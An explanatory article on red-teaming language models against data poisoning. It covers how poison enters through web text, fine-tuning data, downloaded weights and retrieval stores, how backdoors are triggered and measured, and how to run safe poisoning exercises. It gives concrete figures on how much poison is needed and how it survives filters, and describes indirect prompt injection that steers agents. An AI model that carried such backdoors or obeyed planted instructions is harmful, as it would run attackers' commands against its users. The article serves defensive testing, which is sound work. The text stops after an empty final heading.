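# Continuous red teaming of language models against data poisoning

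## What data poisoning is and where it enters a language model system

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone plants material in the data a machine-learning system learns from, so that the system later behaves as the attacker wants. A taxonomy of such attacks by NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it as a case where an adversary controls part of the training data. For language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, the term now also covers attacks that don't involve training. Many of these systems search a collection of documents before they answer, and a document planted in that collection can change the answer. NIST calls this knowledge base poisoning. In both cases, the planted document or example is called the poison.

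Red teaming means attacking a system on its owner's behalf to find its flaws. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) traces the practice from military war games through cybersecurity to AI. Microsoft's account of its own work, *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (2025), stresses that a red team imitates real attacks on the whole system, including the software around the model. To test for poisoning, a red team plants harmless poison and observes the effect, or looks for poison that someone else may have left. *Reality Check* (2025), a paper on evaluating AI in real use, suggests testing periodically because an update can introduce a vulnerability that the previous version did not have.

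Concern about data poisoning predates language models. In *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?*, Barreno, Nelson and colleagues (2006) considered attacks on spam filters and network intrusion detectors. They separated causative attacks, which alter what a system learns, from exploratory attacks, which only probe the finished system, and they suggested a special test set of known intrusions and close variants to catch the causative kind. In *BadNets*, Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) applied the idea to neural networks. They trained an image classifier to read stop signs with a sticker on them as speed limit signs, while its accuracy on ordinary images fell by less than 1%. When they retrained a backdoored US sign classifier on Swedish signs, the sticker still cut its accuracy by 25% on average. Later researchers applied the same attack to language models, and by 2026 to agents, which are models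 that carry out tasks by issuing commands.

### From web page to working application

Few developers publish their training data, but the Allen Institute for AI did so for Olmo 3, a family of models with 7 and 32 billion parameters. It released the data and the intermediate versions of the models from every stage (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025), which makes Olmo 3 convenient to follow from start to finish.

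Training begins with pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) in a large body of text. For Olmo 3, this text contained up to 5.9 trillion tokens, and most of the documents came from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Anyone who can put text on a page that the archive copies may be able to get it into the training data. An attacker can edit Wikipedia, buy an expired domain that a dataset still points to, or leave comments on other people's sites.

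Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, estimated how often a comment planted on a web page would survive extraction and filtering. They scanned 181,857 archived pages and found comment sections on 3.4% of them. In saved copies, they replaced real comments with their own text, then ran the pages through the tools used to prepare Olmo 3's data. The extractor kept 71.9% of the planted comments. Rule-based filters, which check features such as length and repetition, passed 28.8% of the remaining pages. A language filter passed 40.4% of those, and a quality filter passed 47.1% of what was left, so 5.5% passed all three. Overall, a planted comment would get through on about 0.13% of crawled pages (0.034 × 0.719 × 0.055).

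Though small, that is about twice Wikipedia's share of the same collection. It also assumes the attacker tries pages blindly, whereas on a page known to have comments, the last two factors alone give a chance of about 4%. The attacker may also need few documents. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-Constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that 250 were enough across a wide range of model sizes. However, the 3.4% assumes the attacker can post on every page with a comment system, and log-ins and moderators would lower it. The same analysis ruled out web advertisements as a route because their text never appears in what the crawler saves.

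Olmo 3 next went through midtraining on 100 billion tokens, which included instructions and worked reasoning, and then trained on long documents, many of them academic PDFs. Outsiders write academic PDFs too, so poisoned text could also enter through them, though Graf and colleagues' estimate covers only the web crawl.

Post-training then turns the text predictor into an assistant or agent. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference training, it sees a better and a worse answer to the same question and learns to favor the better one. In reinforcement learning, it attempts tasks, a program or human raters judge the attempts, and training rewards the good ones.

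These datasets are far smaller and developers curate them more closely, yet outsiders still write part of them. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026), which reused most of the Olmo 3 recipe, lists 302,406 examples from the WildChat collection among about 2.1 million for supervised fine-tuning, and 30,248 among about 150,000 preference pairs. Zhao, Ren and colleagues (*WildChat*, 2024) gathered that collection by offering the public free use of ChatGPT in exchange for the transcripts. Roughly one fine-tuning example in seven therefore comes from a source that anyone could contribute to. Contributors write the user's side of the conversation directly but can only influence the reply.

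Souly and colleagues point out that an attacker could also infiltrate the contractors from whom developers often buy fine-tuning data. They add that researchers have studied how practical this is less than they have studied how practical it is to poison the web. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) describes crowdsourced and community datasets as similarly vulnerable, because organisations find them hard to vet.

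Once a developer releases the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, anyone can download them, alter them and post the result under a plausible name. NIST calls this model poisoning. Because the attacker controls the training run, they don't have to get poisoned data past filters.

The last point of entry is the application. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the software searches a document collection for passages related to the user's question and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. This lets a company keep its assistant up to date without retraining it. But the prompt contains both instructions and retrieved text, and nothing in its format reliably marks which is which. In *Not what you've signed up for*, Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) used the name indirect prompt injection for attacks that hide instructions in material the model reads, rather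 than in what the user types. They showed that invisible text on a web page could steer Microsoft's Bing Chat when it read the page. Emails and shared code can also carry such instructions, and the danger has grown as models have gained the ability to act on what they read.

### What the poison does

Poison can leave a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave when a trigger is present and act normally otherwise. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning*, planted one in agents that work at a computer's command line. Their poison made up 0.1% of the pretraining text and taught the model to run an attacker's command whenever its input included a file path containing a certain company's name. After post-training on only clean data, the largest model, with 4 billion parameters, still issued the command at least once in 32 tries on 92.7% of prompts with such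 a path. None of the test paths had appeared in the poison.

Other poison shifts the model's general behaviour and needs no trigger. In a second experiment, Graf and colleagues trained small models on text that favoured one of two rival firms, such as Boeing over Airbus. The models then gave new sentences favouring that firm a higher probability than the same sentences with the two names swapped. Later fine-tuning on clean data removed much of this effect, especially in the larger models. A bias like this can affect anyone who asks about the subject. Because there is no trigger to add or remove, a tester needs an unpoisoned model for comparison. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) describes such attacks as having an "identity trigger", meaning that the attacker leaves the user's input unchanged.

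Unlike poison in training data, poison in retrieved text does not change the model's weights. It may be a false fact, such as the wrong deadline for returning goods on a planted page, and a model that repeats it is working as designed. It may also be an instruction, which the model should ignore. Deleting the document usually ends the effect, whereas a backdoor learned in training stays in every copy of the model. The effect can outlast the document if the application has copied the text into long-term memory, a possibility that Greshake and colleagues raised.

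### Defining and measuring a backdoor

Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, who built a scanner for unknown triggers, define a backdoored model as one that follows a conditional policy. Write p(y | x) for the probability that the model produces output y when given input x, and T for the trigger. Then:

p(y | x) = p_t(y | x), if x contains T

p(y | x) = p_b(y | x), otherwise

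Here p_b is the model's baseline behaviour and p_t is the target behaviour that the attacker wants once the trigger appears. Both are distributions over possible outputs. The target can be one fixed sentence or a broad category such as "code with a security flaw in it". The trigger can be a fixed string or a family of strings, like the file paths in Hu and colleagues' experiment.

Real backdoors are less exact than the formula. Bullwinkel and colleagues found that parts of a trigger often worked as well as the whole. In one very small model, a single token from a longer trigger produced the target behaviour about half the time. A measurement therefore has to cover inputs that resemble the trigger, as well as the trigger itself.

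Suppose testers have trained a model to answer in German whenever a prompt contains the phrase "blue lantern". German is a harmless stand-in for whatever an attacker might want. They send it 1,400 English prompts and count the replies (the numbers are invented):

| Prompts | Sent | Answered in German | Answered in English |
|---|---|---|---|
| With "blue lantern" | 200 | 184 | 16 |
| With a lookalike, "blue lamp" | 200 | 24 | 176 |
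| With neither phrase | 1,000 | 3 | 997 |

- Attack success rate is the share of triggered prompts that produce the target behaviour: 184 / 200 = 92%.
- False trigger rate is the share of prompts without the trigger that produce it anyway: 3 / 1,000 = 0.3%.
- Near-trigger accuracy is the share of lookalike prompts on which the model still behaves normally: 176 / 200 = 88%.
- Clean accuracy, as Souly and colleagues use the term, is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model behaves normally: 997 / 1,000 = 99.7%, or one minus the false trigger rate.

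Clean accuracy has a second meaning, which causes confusion. Fendley and colleagues trace this meaning to work on classifiers, where it was the share of ordinary test questions that the poisoned model got right. They use "clean performance" for the broader idea. If the model above answered 410 of 500 exam questions correctly, its clean accuracy in this sense would be 82%, whatever language it used. Either figure can change without the other, so readers have to check which one a test result gives.

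Near-trigger accuracy indicates how easily someone could trigger the backdoor by accident. At 88%, a tester who typed "blue lamp" a few dozen times would probably notice something odd. At 100%, only the exact phrase would trigger it. Even a low false trigger rate, such as 0.3%, would produce 3,000 unexpected answers in German a day if the model received a million prompts a day.

Language model outputs are partly random, so the same prompt may trigger the backdoor on one try but not the next. Pass@k is the share of prompts for which at least one of k sampled answers shows the target behaviour. Hu and colleagues' 92.7% is a Pass@32. This measure suits an attacker who can try many times and needs only one success, but it is much looser than the success rate per answer. If each answer had only a 5% chance of showing the behaviour, the chance of at least one success in 32 answers would be 1 −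 0.95^32, or about 81%.

In a retrieval system, an attack succeeds when the system retrieves the planted document and the model acts on it. If the system retrieves the document for 60 of 100 questions and the model acts on it in 30 of those 60 cases, the retrieval rate is 60%, the follow rate is 50%, and the attack succeeds on 30% of questions.

### Why ordinary evaluation misses a backdoor

Developers normally judge a model by its score on a fixed set of questions. Those questions do not contain the trigger, so a backdoored model and a clean one behave alike on all of them, as the second line of the definition states. Even if one question in a set of 10,000 did contain the trigger, the answer to it would change the score by only 0.01 percentage points.

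Hu and colleagues' results support this. After pretraining, their poisoned 4-billion-parameter models averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for an unpoisoned model. After post-training, the poisoned models were slightly better at predicting the first word of the right shell command and slightly worse at producing the whole command. Someone choosing a model on these scores might well have picked a poisoned one. On the same ordinary shell tasks, the poisoned models issued the planted command in 0.0% of samples.

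One response is to test with out-of-distribution prompts, which are inputs unlike those the model was trained on or is normally tested with, such as stray symbols, mixed scripts or fragments of log files. An attacker who does not want ordinary users to set off the backdoor by accident has reason to choose a rare trigger, and ordinary test sets lack rare strings. But strange prompts alone would not have covered Hu and colleagues' more successful trigger, a plausible file path that looks unremarkable to a person and would be routine on the targeted company's own machines.

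### Which test fits which entry point

Four kinds of test follow from all this, and each needs a different sort of access.

| Where material enters | Who can add it | Test that fits |
|---|---|---|
| Web pages, PDFs and other pretraining text | Anyone who can publish or comment | Train a model on planted documents and measure the effect |
| Chat logs, contractors' answers, human ratings | Chatbot users, contractors, raters | Fine-tune a copy on planted examples and measure the effect |
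| Downloaded weights | Whoever trained or altered the model | Search for a hidden trigger; probe with unusual prompts |
| Searchable documents, web pages, email | Anyone who can edit, publish or send | Plant harmless documents in a copy of the collection |

Training on planted data shows how vulnerable a training process is, but not whether a particular finished model already has a backdoor. Testers can look for one by searching for triggers or probing the model with unusual prompts. Both methods apply wherever in training the poison entered, so they also suit a developer who suspects its own data. Bullwinkel and colleagues' scanner needs the model's files, while probing requires only sending prompts and reading the answers. Neither is much help against a general shift in behaviour, which has no trigger to find. A model that passes all of these tests can still repeat a false statement from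 a document that someone has just added to the collection it retrieves from, so the retrieval system needs its own test.

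## Choosing which attack to simulate

Before planting or searching for poison, a red team has to describe one attack in enough detail that two people would build the same test from the description. A plan to "test for poisoning" is too vague, because the team could plant almost anything almost anywhere. *Agents of Chaos* (2026), a survey of attacks on AI agents, treats delivery, insertion, activation, capability, objective and impact as independent properties of an attack, and a test plan can specify each one.

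Suppose a company buys example answers from a contractor, fine-tunes a coding assistant on them and lets it run commands on developers' machines. It might fill them in like this:

| Property | Question for the team | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery | How does the poison arrive? | In a contractor's batch of example answers |
| Insertion | Where does it take hold? | Supervised fine-tuning |
| Activation | What sets it off? | A file path containing "blue-lantern" |
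| Capability | What can the model do at that moment? | Run shell commands |
| Objective | What does the attacker want? | To have their own command run (in the test, one that creates an empty file) |
| Impact | What would a real attack cost? | Control of a developer's machine |

Few teams have the resources to test every combination, so they have to judge which routes a real attacker could use. For example, a company that only downloads finished models gains little from simulating poisoned comments on web pages, because it doesn't control the web crawl.

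### Public web text

To poison pretraining data, an attacker must get text onto pages that a crawler copies, and the text must get past the developer's filters. The 0.13% estimate in the previous section comes from a method that Graf and colleagues call HALFLIFE. It multiplies three probabilities:

P(include) = P(injectable) × P(captured | injectable) × P(not filtered | captured, injectable)

The first is the chance that a page accepts text from outsiders, the second is the chance that the extraction software keeps the planted text, and the third is the chance that the page then passes the filters.

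The planted comments were question-and-answer pairs averaging 37.5 words. Of the pages with planted comments, 5.5% passed the filters, only slightly fewer than the 7.2% of pages with their original comments. The researchers also had GPT-4.1 revise comments over several rounds, using feedback from the filters, but the pass rate did not rise significantly. This may be because the filters judge whole pages, and an attacker can't change the article above the comment.

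To avoid harming real sites, Graf and colleagues posted only to their own copies of WordPress, the most common comment platform, with default settings that allowed anonymous comments. All three automated posting methods worked. Real sites are often stricter. In a larger sample of archived pages, only 84,429 of 372,883 pages with comments, or 23%, let people post without an account.

To get n documents into the training data, an attacker has to try about n/p pages, where p is the chance that an attempt gets a document included. Souly and colleagues found 250 documents sufficient, so an attacker choosing pages blindly would have to try about 190,000. If the attacker can use only forms that need no account, p falls to about 0.03% and the number rises to roughly 820,000. But an attacker who finds such forms before posting would need only about 6,300 posts (250 / (0.719 × 0.055)), provided that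 moderators leave them up.

Some developers also have a language model rewrite web pages in cleaner prose before training on them. Graf and colleagues tested this step separately by planting four kinds of poison in pages that had passed the filters and asking GPT-4o-mini to paraphrase each paragraph.

| Planted text | Pages | What had to survive | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| A claim that one firm is better than another | 300 | The claim | 65.3% |
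| A harmful answer after a trigger | 300 | The trigger | 6.7% |
| Gibberish after a trigger | 257 | Trigger and gibberish | 1.2% |
| The question repeated after a trigger | 310 | The repetition | 1.0% |

The harmful answers survived in 70% of cases, but without the trigger, a model no longer learns the intended backdoor from them. Models learned to produce gibberish from Souly and colleagues' 250 documents, a type of poison that paraphrasing almost always destroyed. The workload figures above therefore apply to developers who don't rewrite their data. Developers who do rewrite it would learn more from simulating false claims, or triggers that look like ordinary text, than from simulating rare strings.

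In Graf and colleagues' experiment with rival firms, the largest model, with 1.3 billion parameters, preferred the attacker's chosen firm in 52.5% of comparisons without poison in its training data. This rose to 63.7% when poison made up 0.001% of the training tokens, and to 71.5% at 0.1%. After fine-tuning on clean data, the unpoisoned model scored 51.3% and the two poisoned ones 53.6% and 54.0%. The effect disappeared at this model size when the planted text had no labels marking question and answer.

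In a collection the size of Olmo 3's, even 0.001% is 59 million tokens, or about 1.2 million surviving comments at 50 tokens each. At a 4% survival rate, the attacker would have to post about 30 million. Fewer might be enough if the number of copies matters more than their share of the data, as Souly and colleagues found for backdoors, but Graf and colleagues set the amount of poison as a share of the data. On present evidence, comments are a practical way to plant a backdoor, but using them to shift a large model's opinions would be laborious.

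All these estimates come from one public crawl and one set of filters tuned for English. Commercial developers may crawl and filter differently, and the saved pages don't show whether a site's server would have blocked a bot. Graf and colleagues suspect that attackers could saturate smaller languages more easily. A developer can repeat the method on its own pages and filters to get its own figure, without training a model. It can then repeat the test with each defence that Graf and colleagues propose, such as stripping out comments, flagging pages with open forms, or comparing a page with an earlier copy.

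Poison can also undermine filters by never containing the text it teaches a model. In *Winter Soldier*, Bouaziz, Videau and colleagues (2025) taught language models to give a secret response to a secret prompt, though neither appeared in the training data. They worked out how training on the secret pair would change a model's weights, then used an optimiser to write other texts that would push the weights in nearly the same direction. Poisoning fewer than 0.005% of the training tokens was enough. They proposed the technique as a way for dataset owners to prove that someone had trained on their data, but an attacker could use it too.

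A developer who learned the trigger and searched the corpus for it would find nothing, and a filter that looks for examples of the target behaviour would also miss the poison. Filters for odd-looking text might still catch it, and paraphrasing might make it ineffective, since the effect depends on exact wording. A team testing its filters should therefore include some poison without the trigger, because the filters may look better than they are if every planted document contains it.

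There are documented cases of people planting web content on a large scale, though how it reaches chatbots is often unclear. In March 2025 NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported on a pro-Kremlin network called Pravda that had published 3.6 million articles in 2024. Ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims in about a third of their answers to test questions. Seven of them cited its articles, so at least part of the effect came through web search. TechRadar's *The 'poison AI' movement wants to corrupt ChatGPT and Gemini* describes activists who openly want to spoil the data that models learn from.

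### Fine-tuning data from outsiders

Here the attacker must control some of the examples, whether by working as a contractor, being a user whose chats the developer collects, or publishing a dataset that others download. Publishing a dataset takes little more than an account on a sharing site. An unconfirmed first-person report in The Gupta Log (2026) describes uploading a backdoored set of code examples in October 2025 to Hugging Face, the main site for sharing models and datasets. The set was reportedly downloaded 2,400 times in six months. Downloads alone don't show that anyone trained a model on the data, but they suggest that a poisoned dataset can stay publicly available for months.

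*Trained to betray* (Minnich, Eliahu and colleagues, 2026), a post from Microsoft's security researchers and AI red team, discusses how poisoned datasets and models can lead a coding agent to run an attacker's commands. Agents also give attackers a new way to poison training data, because developers often record one model working on live websites and train another on the recordings. The attacker only has to control a page that the first model visits. If that model obeys instructions hidden in the page, the recording becomes poisoned training data for the second.

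With so little evidence on contractors, a test has to assume that one is malicious, and the result depends heavily on how much that person can contribute. The team should therefore plant no more examples than one contractor could plausibly submit, and put them through the same review as any other batch.

### A downloaded model

An attacker who shares a poisoned model must alter the weights, by fine-tuning or by editing them directly, and then persuade someone to download the model. Several demonstrations suggest that altering the weights is cheap. TechNews' *AI 投毒成本低到嚇人* (2026) reports that Katie Paxton-Fear, a lecturer at Manchester Metropolitan University who also works for the security company Semgrep, poisoned an open-weight model for under $100. *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* (Priyadarshini, 2026) reports that it took her about an hour. ThreatCluster's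 *AI Supply Chain Attacks and Model Poisoning Threats* (2026), a summary of the news coverage, reports that just ten malicious training examples made the model execute remote code.

Others describe similar results. slabb, in *The quietest backdoor runs on your own GPU*, reports that the security company ProjectDiscovery spent under $50 backdooring a 7-billion-parameter model. Inside a coding agent, the model behaved normally until a trigger phrase appeared, then stole credentials. Chaos Labs needed one day, according to the title of its *We Backdoored an Open Model in One Day*. In AISLE's *The Model That Fixes Your Code Might Hack the Linux Kernel*, a researcher backdoored five open models using a LoRA adapter, a small set of extra weights that takes little compute to train. The models inserted the planted code every time they were asked to change the Linux kernel, and behaved normally on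 every other task tried.

Getting people to download the model is the harder part, but real attackers have managed it with other kinds of malicious file. In May 2026, a fake copy of an OpenAI model reached Hugging Face's trending list, according to The Hacker News' *Fake OpenAI Privacy Filter Repo Hits #1* (2026). The attackers had copied the original's description word for word, and their repository installed software that steals information from Windows computers.

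That was ordinary malware, which runs as a program on the victim's computer. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) distinguishes it from model poisoning, where the model has learned the bad behaviour and the file contains no malicious code. Scanners can find malware, so statistics about "malicious models" mostly concern malware. The Next Web (2026) reported that the company Protect AI had examined more than four million models and found about 352,000 "unsafe or suspicious issues" in 51,700 of them. Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned 3.27 million repositories for tampering with one common file format and found five malicious models, which had been downloaded 2,428 times in total. The first count is much larger partly because it includes anything suspicious in any format. Neither count measures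 how many models contain a learned backdoor.

Düzgün's main case falls between the two kinds. The attackers hid a malicious program at the end of the model file. Later they altered the chat template, the text that software wraps around each prompt, so that the model would print the command that unpacks the program. The attack changed the model's behavior without retraining it. Testers who load only the weights, with their own template, would miss the attack. They need to test the file as users would run it, and test again if its publisher changes it.

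Semgrep's *You Can't Reverse Engineer Your Way Out of the AI Supply Chain* stated in July 2026 that there was no public evidence of anyone deliberately poisoning a widely used open model. Banerjee, writing for the compute policy team at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, cautions against relying on such silence because nobody hears about the most successful sabotage. Victims don't like to publicise it, and attackers have no reason to. Nobody knows how common this route is, so the case for simulating it rests on how few resources it takes and how much damage it could do.

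### A document store that others can edit

To poison a retrieval system, an attacker needs write access to a source the model reads, such as a company wiki, a support inbox or a shared code repository. The attack doesn't depend on training the model, so it is often the easiest to carry out and to simulate.

A careless simulation can make a system look safer than it is. *Trojan Horse* (2026) describes a tool that plants instructions in code repositories for coding agents to read. With random placement and a single attempt, the instructions got agents to leak data 2.9% of the time and never got them to destroy it. The full tool chose places the agent was likely to trust and used failed attempts to improve later ones. Against the two most vulnerable agent programs, it succeeded 75% and 74% of the time across four kinds of planted material. A test plan should therefore state how many attempts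 the simulated attacker gets and whether that attacker can see the results.

### What the tester's access allows

Once the team has chosen a route, its access to the model determines which tests it can run. Semgrep argues that nobody can inspect a model's published weights as they would a program, and that no reliable way to detect backdoors exists. *Why Semgrep Is Wrong About Open Weights*, a reply on the security blog flyingpenguin, points out that comparing weights, reconstructing triggers and reading a model's internal activity all require the kind of access that open weights provide. Both claims can be true, because having the weights makes more tests possible without guaranteeing that any of them will find a backdoor.

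| Tester's access | Tests it allows | What remains out of reach |
|---|---|---|
| Chat interface only | Unusual prompts; suspected triggers, each tried many times | Anything that requires reading the weights |
| Weights | The above, plus automated trigger search, study of internal activity, and fine-tuning a copy on planted examples | A direct comparison with the model before someone altered it |
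| Weights and the original base model | The above, plus comparing the two models' weights and answers | Backdoors that were already in the base model |
| Training data and the means to train | Searching the data for suspicious text; running planted text through the filters; training with and without poison | Finding poison like *Winter Soldier*'s by searching for its trigger |
| A copy of the document store and search software | Planting documents and measuring retrieval and follow rates | Backdoors in the weights |

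The rows describe separate kinds of access, so a team may have several. A company that rents a model through a chat interface may still control its own documents, and can then run a thorough retrieval test but not a thorough backdoor test. flyingpenguin points out another drawback of renting, that the provider can replace the model without telling anyone, whereas a downloaded file stays the same until someone changes it. Testers of a rented model should record the date and any version number the provider gives.

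### What OWASP, MITRE and NIST ask for

Three public guides address data poisoning, each with a different purpose. The most practical is OWASP's 2025 list of the ten main risks for language model applications, which includes data and model poisoning as entry LLM04. OWASP, a nonprofit that works on software security, advises teams to record where data came from, vet suppliers, keep versions of datasets so that changes show up, restrict which sources a model can access, and test the model's robustness with red teaming.

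MITRE ATLAS is a catalogue of techniques for attacking AI systems, kept by the American research organisation MITRE. It has separate entries for poisoning training data, manipulating a model and poisoning a retrieval collection, and its advice on validating models includes testing for backdoor triggers. Its case studies can serve as ready-made scenarios. In one, reproduced in Prompt Risk DB's *Organization Confusion on Hugging Face*, a company's employees uploaded private models to a Hugging Face organisation that they mistook for their company's. The researcher who controlled it could then put malware in a model and upload it again.

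NIST AI 100-2, the taxonomy cited in the previous section for its definition of poisoning, classifies attacks by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge, and discusses the limits of known defences. It supplies vocabulary rather than a checklist. None of the three guides specifies how many documents to plant or what attack success rate is acceptable, so the team has to set those numbers itself and should do so before seeing any results.

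### Writing the instructions

The wording of the instructions also affects what a red team finds. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 228 earlier exercises and methods and identified thirteen ways their instructions differed, such as length, use of examples and how exactly they named the risk. They then ran an experiment that varied only the instructions. They took instructions from five real exercises and rewrote each for three kinds of harm at three levels of detail, producing 45 versions. An AI attacker wrote 100 prompts from each version and tried them on five open-weight models, making 22,500 attacks in all.

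Very broad and very specific descriptions of the risk led to more successful attacks than those in between. Short and long instructions also did better than medium-length ones. Attacks succeeded more often when the instructions included examples, and less often when they explicitly defined harm. The pattern held when the researchers used a frontier model as both attacker and target.

These attacks tried to draw harmful answers out of ordinary models, so the results may not carry over to poisoning. A higher success rate also doesn't mean that the attackers found a wider range of problems. Still, instructions could steer testers in a search for backdoors. Testers given a strange string as an example of a trigger will probably try strange strings, and may never try a plausible file path like the one in Hu and colleagues' experiment. One precaution is to give one group a broad brief and another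 a specific one, then compare what they find. Feffer and colleagues also recommend publishing the instructions with the results, since readers can't interpret the results without them.

### Rules for a safe exercise

A poisoning exercise creates the thing it is meant to guard against, so the team needs rules before it starts.

A team should work only on isolated copies. Graf and colleagues got usable estimates by editing saved pages and posting to their own test sites. The upload described in The Gupta Log should not be imitated, because the uploader could count the downloads but could not recall the copies or find out who had trained on them. A team should keep its poisoned data and models in storage that the normal training and release systems can't read. An agent under test should run on a disposable machine with no internet connection and only fake passwords.

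**The target behaviour should be harmless.** It should also be easy for a program to recognise and rare in normal use. Answering in German and creating an empty file with an odd name are two examples. The behaviour should still resemble the real threat in the ways that matter. If the worry is that an agent will run an attacker's command, a model that only prints a strange word is a poor substitute, because the test would skip the step where the agent decides to act.

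The team should keep a register of every item it plants. Each entry should record the exact text, the unique marker inside it, the trigger and target behaviour, where the item was planted, who planted it and when, and every model trained on it. The marker lets the team search for copies that have spread beyond the test. Anyone testing a detection method should not see the register until they have reported their findings.

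After the test, the team must delete or permanently quarantine the planted data and every model trained on it. In a retrieval system, copies of the data can remain in the search index, caches, backups and the assistant's long-term memory. The team must also delete or quarantine the test conversations, because if the developer later collects chat logs for fine-tuning, they could carry the trigger and the target behaviour into the next model. Finally, the team should search for every marker in the register and rerun the triggered prompts on the live system, which should answer them normally.

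## Training on planted data and measuring the effect

A team that can train models can test its training process directly. It trains some copies of a model on data containing different amounts of poison and others on the same data without poison, then measures the attack success rate in each. Plotting that rate against the amount of poison gives a dose-response curve.

Take the company from the previous section, which buys example answers from a contractor and fine-tunes a coding assistant on them. To find out how many bad examples it would take to plant a backdoor, the company could proceed like this:

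1. Choose a harmless target behaviour that a script can check. Here, as before, the assistant creates an empty file when a file path contains "blue-lantern".
2. Write the poison, along with clean examples that match it in task, length and style but have ordinary paths and no extra file.
3. Add different numbers of poison examples to the normal training data, such as 50, 100, 250, 500 and 1,000, and train a model at each dose.
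4. Train a control model in exactly the same way with no poison.
5. Repeat every dose, including zero, with at least three random seeds. A seed is a number that fixes the random choices in training, such as the order of the data.
6. Test every model on new prompts with the trigger, without it, and with lookalikes.

Poor matching in step 2 can produce an effect unrelated to the poison. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned a 14-billion-parameter model on risky financial advice until it misbehaved more generally. Fine-tuning it on just 40 examples of safe advice then seemed to stop the misbehavior, and more risky advice did not bring it back. But the safe answers were much longer than the risky ones, and the apparent improvement largely disappeared once the researchers matched the lengths.

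In *SilentCall*, Pallakonda, Hindsbo and colleagues (2026) closely matched their clean and poisoned data by using every example twice. They generated about 9,000 conversations in which an agent carries out software tasks. The clean copy of each conversation gave a date before 2026. The poisoned copy gave a date in 2026 and contained one extra, unauthorised command, but was otherwise identical. Any difference in the trained model's behaviour between the two dates must come from those changes.

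### 72 models and three doses

The experiment that Souly and colleagues published in October 2025 was the largest of its kind at the time. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters from scratch. They trained each on about 20 tokens per parameter, a ratio that earlier research had found to use computing power efficiently. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and on twice as much data, which made eight combinations of model size and data. For each combination, they tested 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents with three random seeds each, for a total of 72 models.

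The target behaviour was gibberish. Each poisoned document started with up to 1,000 characters of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (a short, rare string) and then 400 to 900 random tokens. Anthropic, the AI company that ran the study with two British institutes, says it chose gibberish because it is easy to measure and can be measured straight after pretraining. To test for something like insecure code, researchers would usually have to fine-tune the model first.

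The measure was perplexity, which is high when text is hard to predict. For N generated tokens:

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × Σ log p(token i | earlier tokens))

A perplexity of 50 means the tokens were, on average, as unpredictable as a random pick from 50 equally likely options. The researchers had each model continue 300 new excerpts, with and without the trigger, and compared the two perplexities. An increase of more than 50 meant the text had visibly broken down.

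The attack failed at every model size with 100 documents and worked at every size with 250. In the runs with the standard amount of data, 250 documents raised perplexity by about 240 in the smallest model and by roughly 400 to 520 in the others. With 500 documents, it rose by about 355 to 460 at all four sizes.

Doubling the number of poisoned documents from 250 to 500 mainly made the backdoor appear sooner. Perplexity began to rise about a quarter of the way through training with 500 documents, and around halfway with 250 for most model sizes, though later for the smallest. In both cases, most models had seen a little over 100 poisoned documents when the rise began, which would explain why a total of 100 was too few.

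As a share of the data, the successful dose was tiny:

- 250 documents × 1,680 tokens on average = 420,000 tokens of poison
- 13 billion parameters × 20 = 260 billion tokens of training data
- 420,000 / 260 billion = 0.00016%

The same 250 documents made up 0.0035% of the 600-million-parameter model's training data, about 22 times their share of the largest model's data. If success had depended on the percentage, the largest model would have needed about 5,400 documents.

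All 72 models were trained on some poisoned data, so the main comparison was between triggered and untriggered prompts within each model. That is good enough for this target, because an ordinary model would not be expected to produce gibberish after one odd string, and the models trained on 100 poisoned documents did not. A subtler target behaviour would need an unpoisoned control.

### Other behaviours and other stages of training

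Souly and colleagues next tried a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. To save money, they resumed training from saved versions of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters. In each poisoned example, they inserted the trigger at a random point and replaced the next 300 tokens with a German translation. The poisoned share of the data ranged from 0.1% to 5%, yet models trained on the same number of poisoned examples had similar attack success rates.

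Models train on batches of examples and adjust their weights once per batch. The share of poison in each batch made some difference to how many poisoned examples the model needed in total. It needed more when half of a batch was poison than when a tenth was. The researchers suggest that a model needs a certain number of separate adjustments to learn the behaviour. This fits another of their runs, in which they trained on batches of 1,024 examples that were all poisoned, and the attack took about four batches, or some 4,000 examples, to work well. A tester who saves time by packing the poison together may therefore overestimate how many poisoned examples an attacker needs.

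The same pattern held in fine-tuning. The researchers taught Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model from Meta, to answer harmful requests when a trigger followed them. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of poisoned examples required. They also used OpenAI's public fine-tuning service to teach GPT-3.5 Turbo to answer in German. Exceeding 80% success took between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the full dataset had 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples.

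The learning rate, which sets how far each adjustment moves the weights, mattered much more. In the 1,000-example dataset, a rate 16 times higher cut the number of poisoned examples needed from 90 to 20.

The order of the training data also mattered, and poisoned examples worked best when spread evenly through fine-tuning. Those placed at the start were mostly ineffective, because the clean data that followed gradually removed the backdoor. Those placed at the end worked if there were at least 100 of them and the learning rate stayed constant, but they had little effect when the rate fell steadily towards zero, a schedule developers often use. The company in the example should therefore use its real learning-rate schedule and put the contractor's batch in its usual place in the training order.

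### Counting examples as well as percentages

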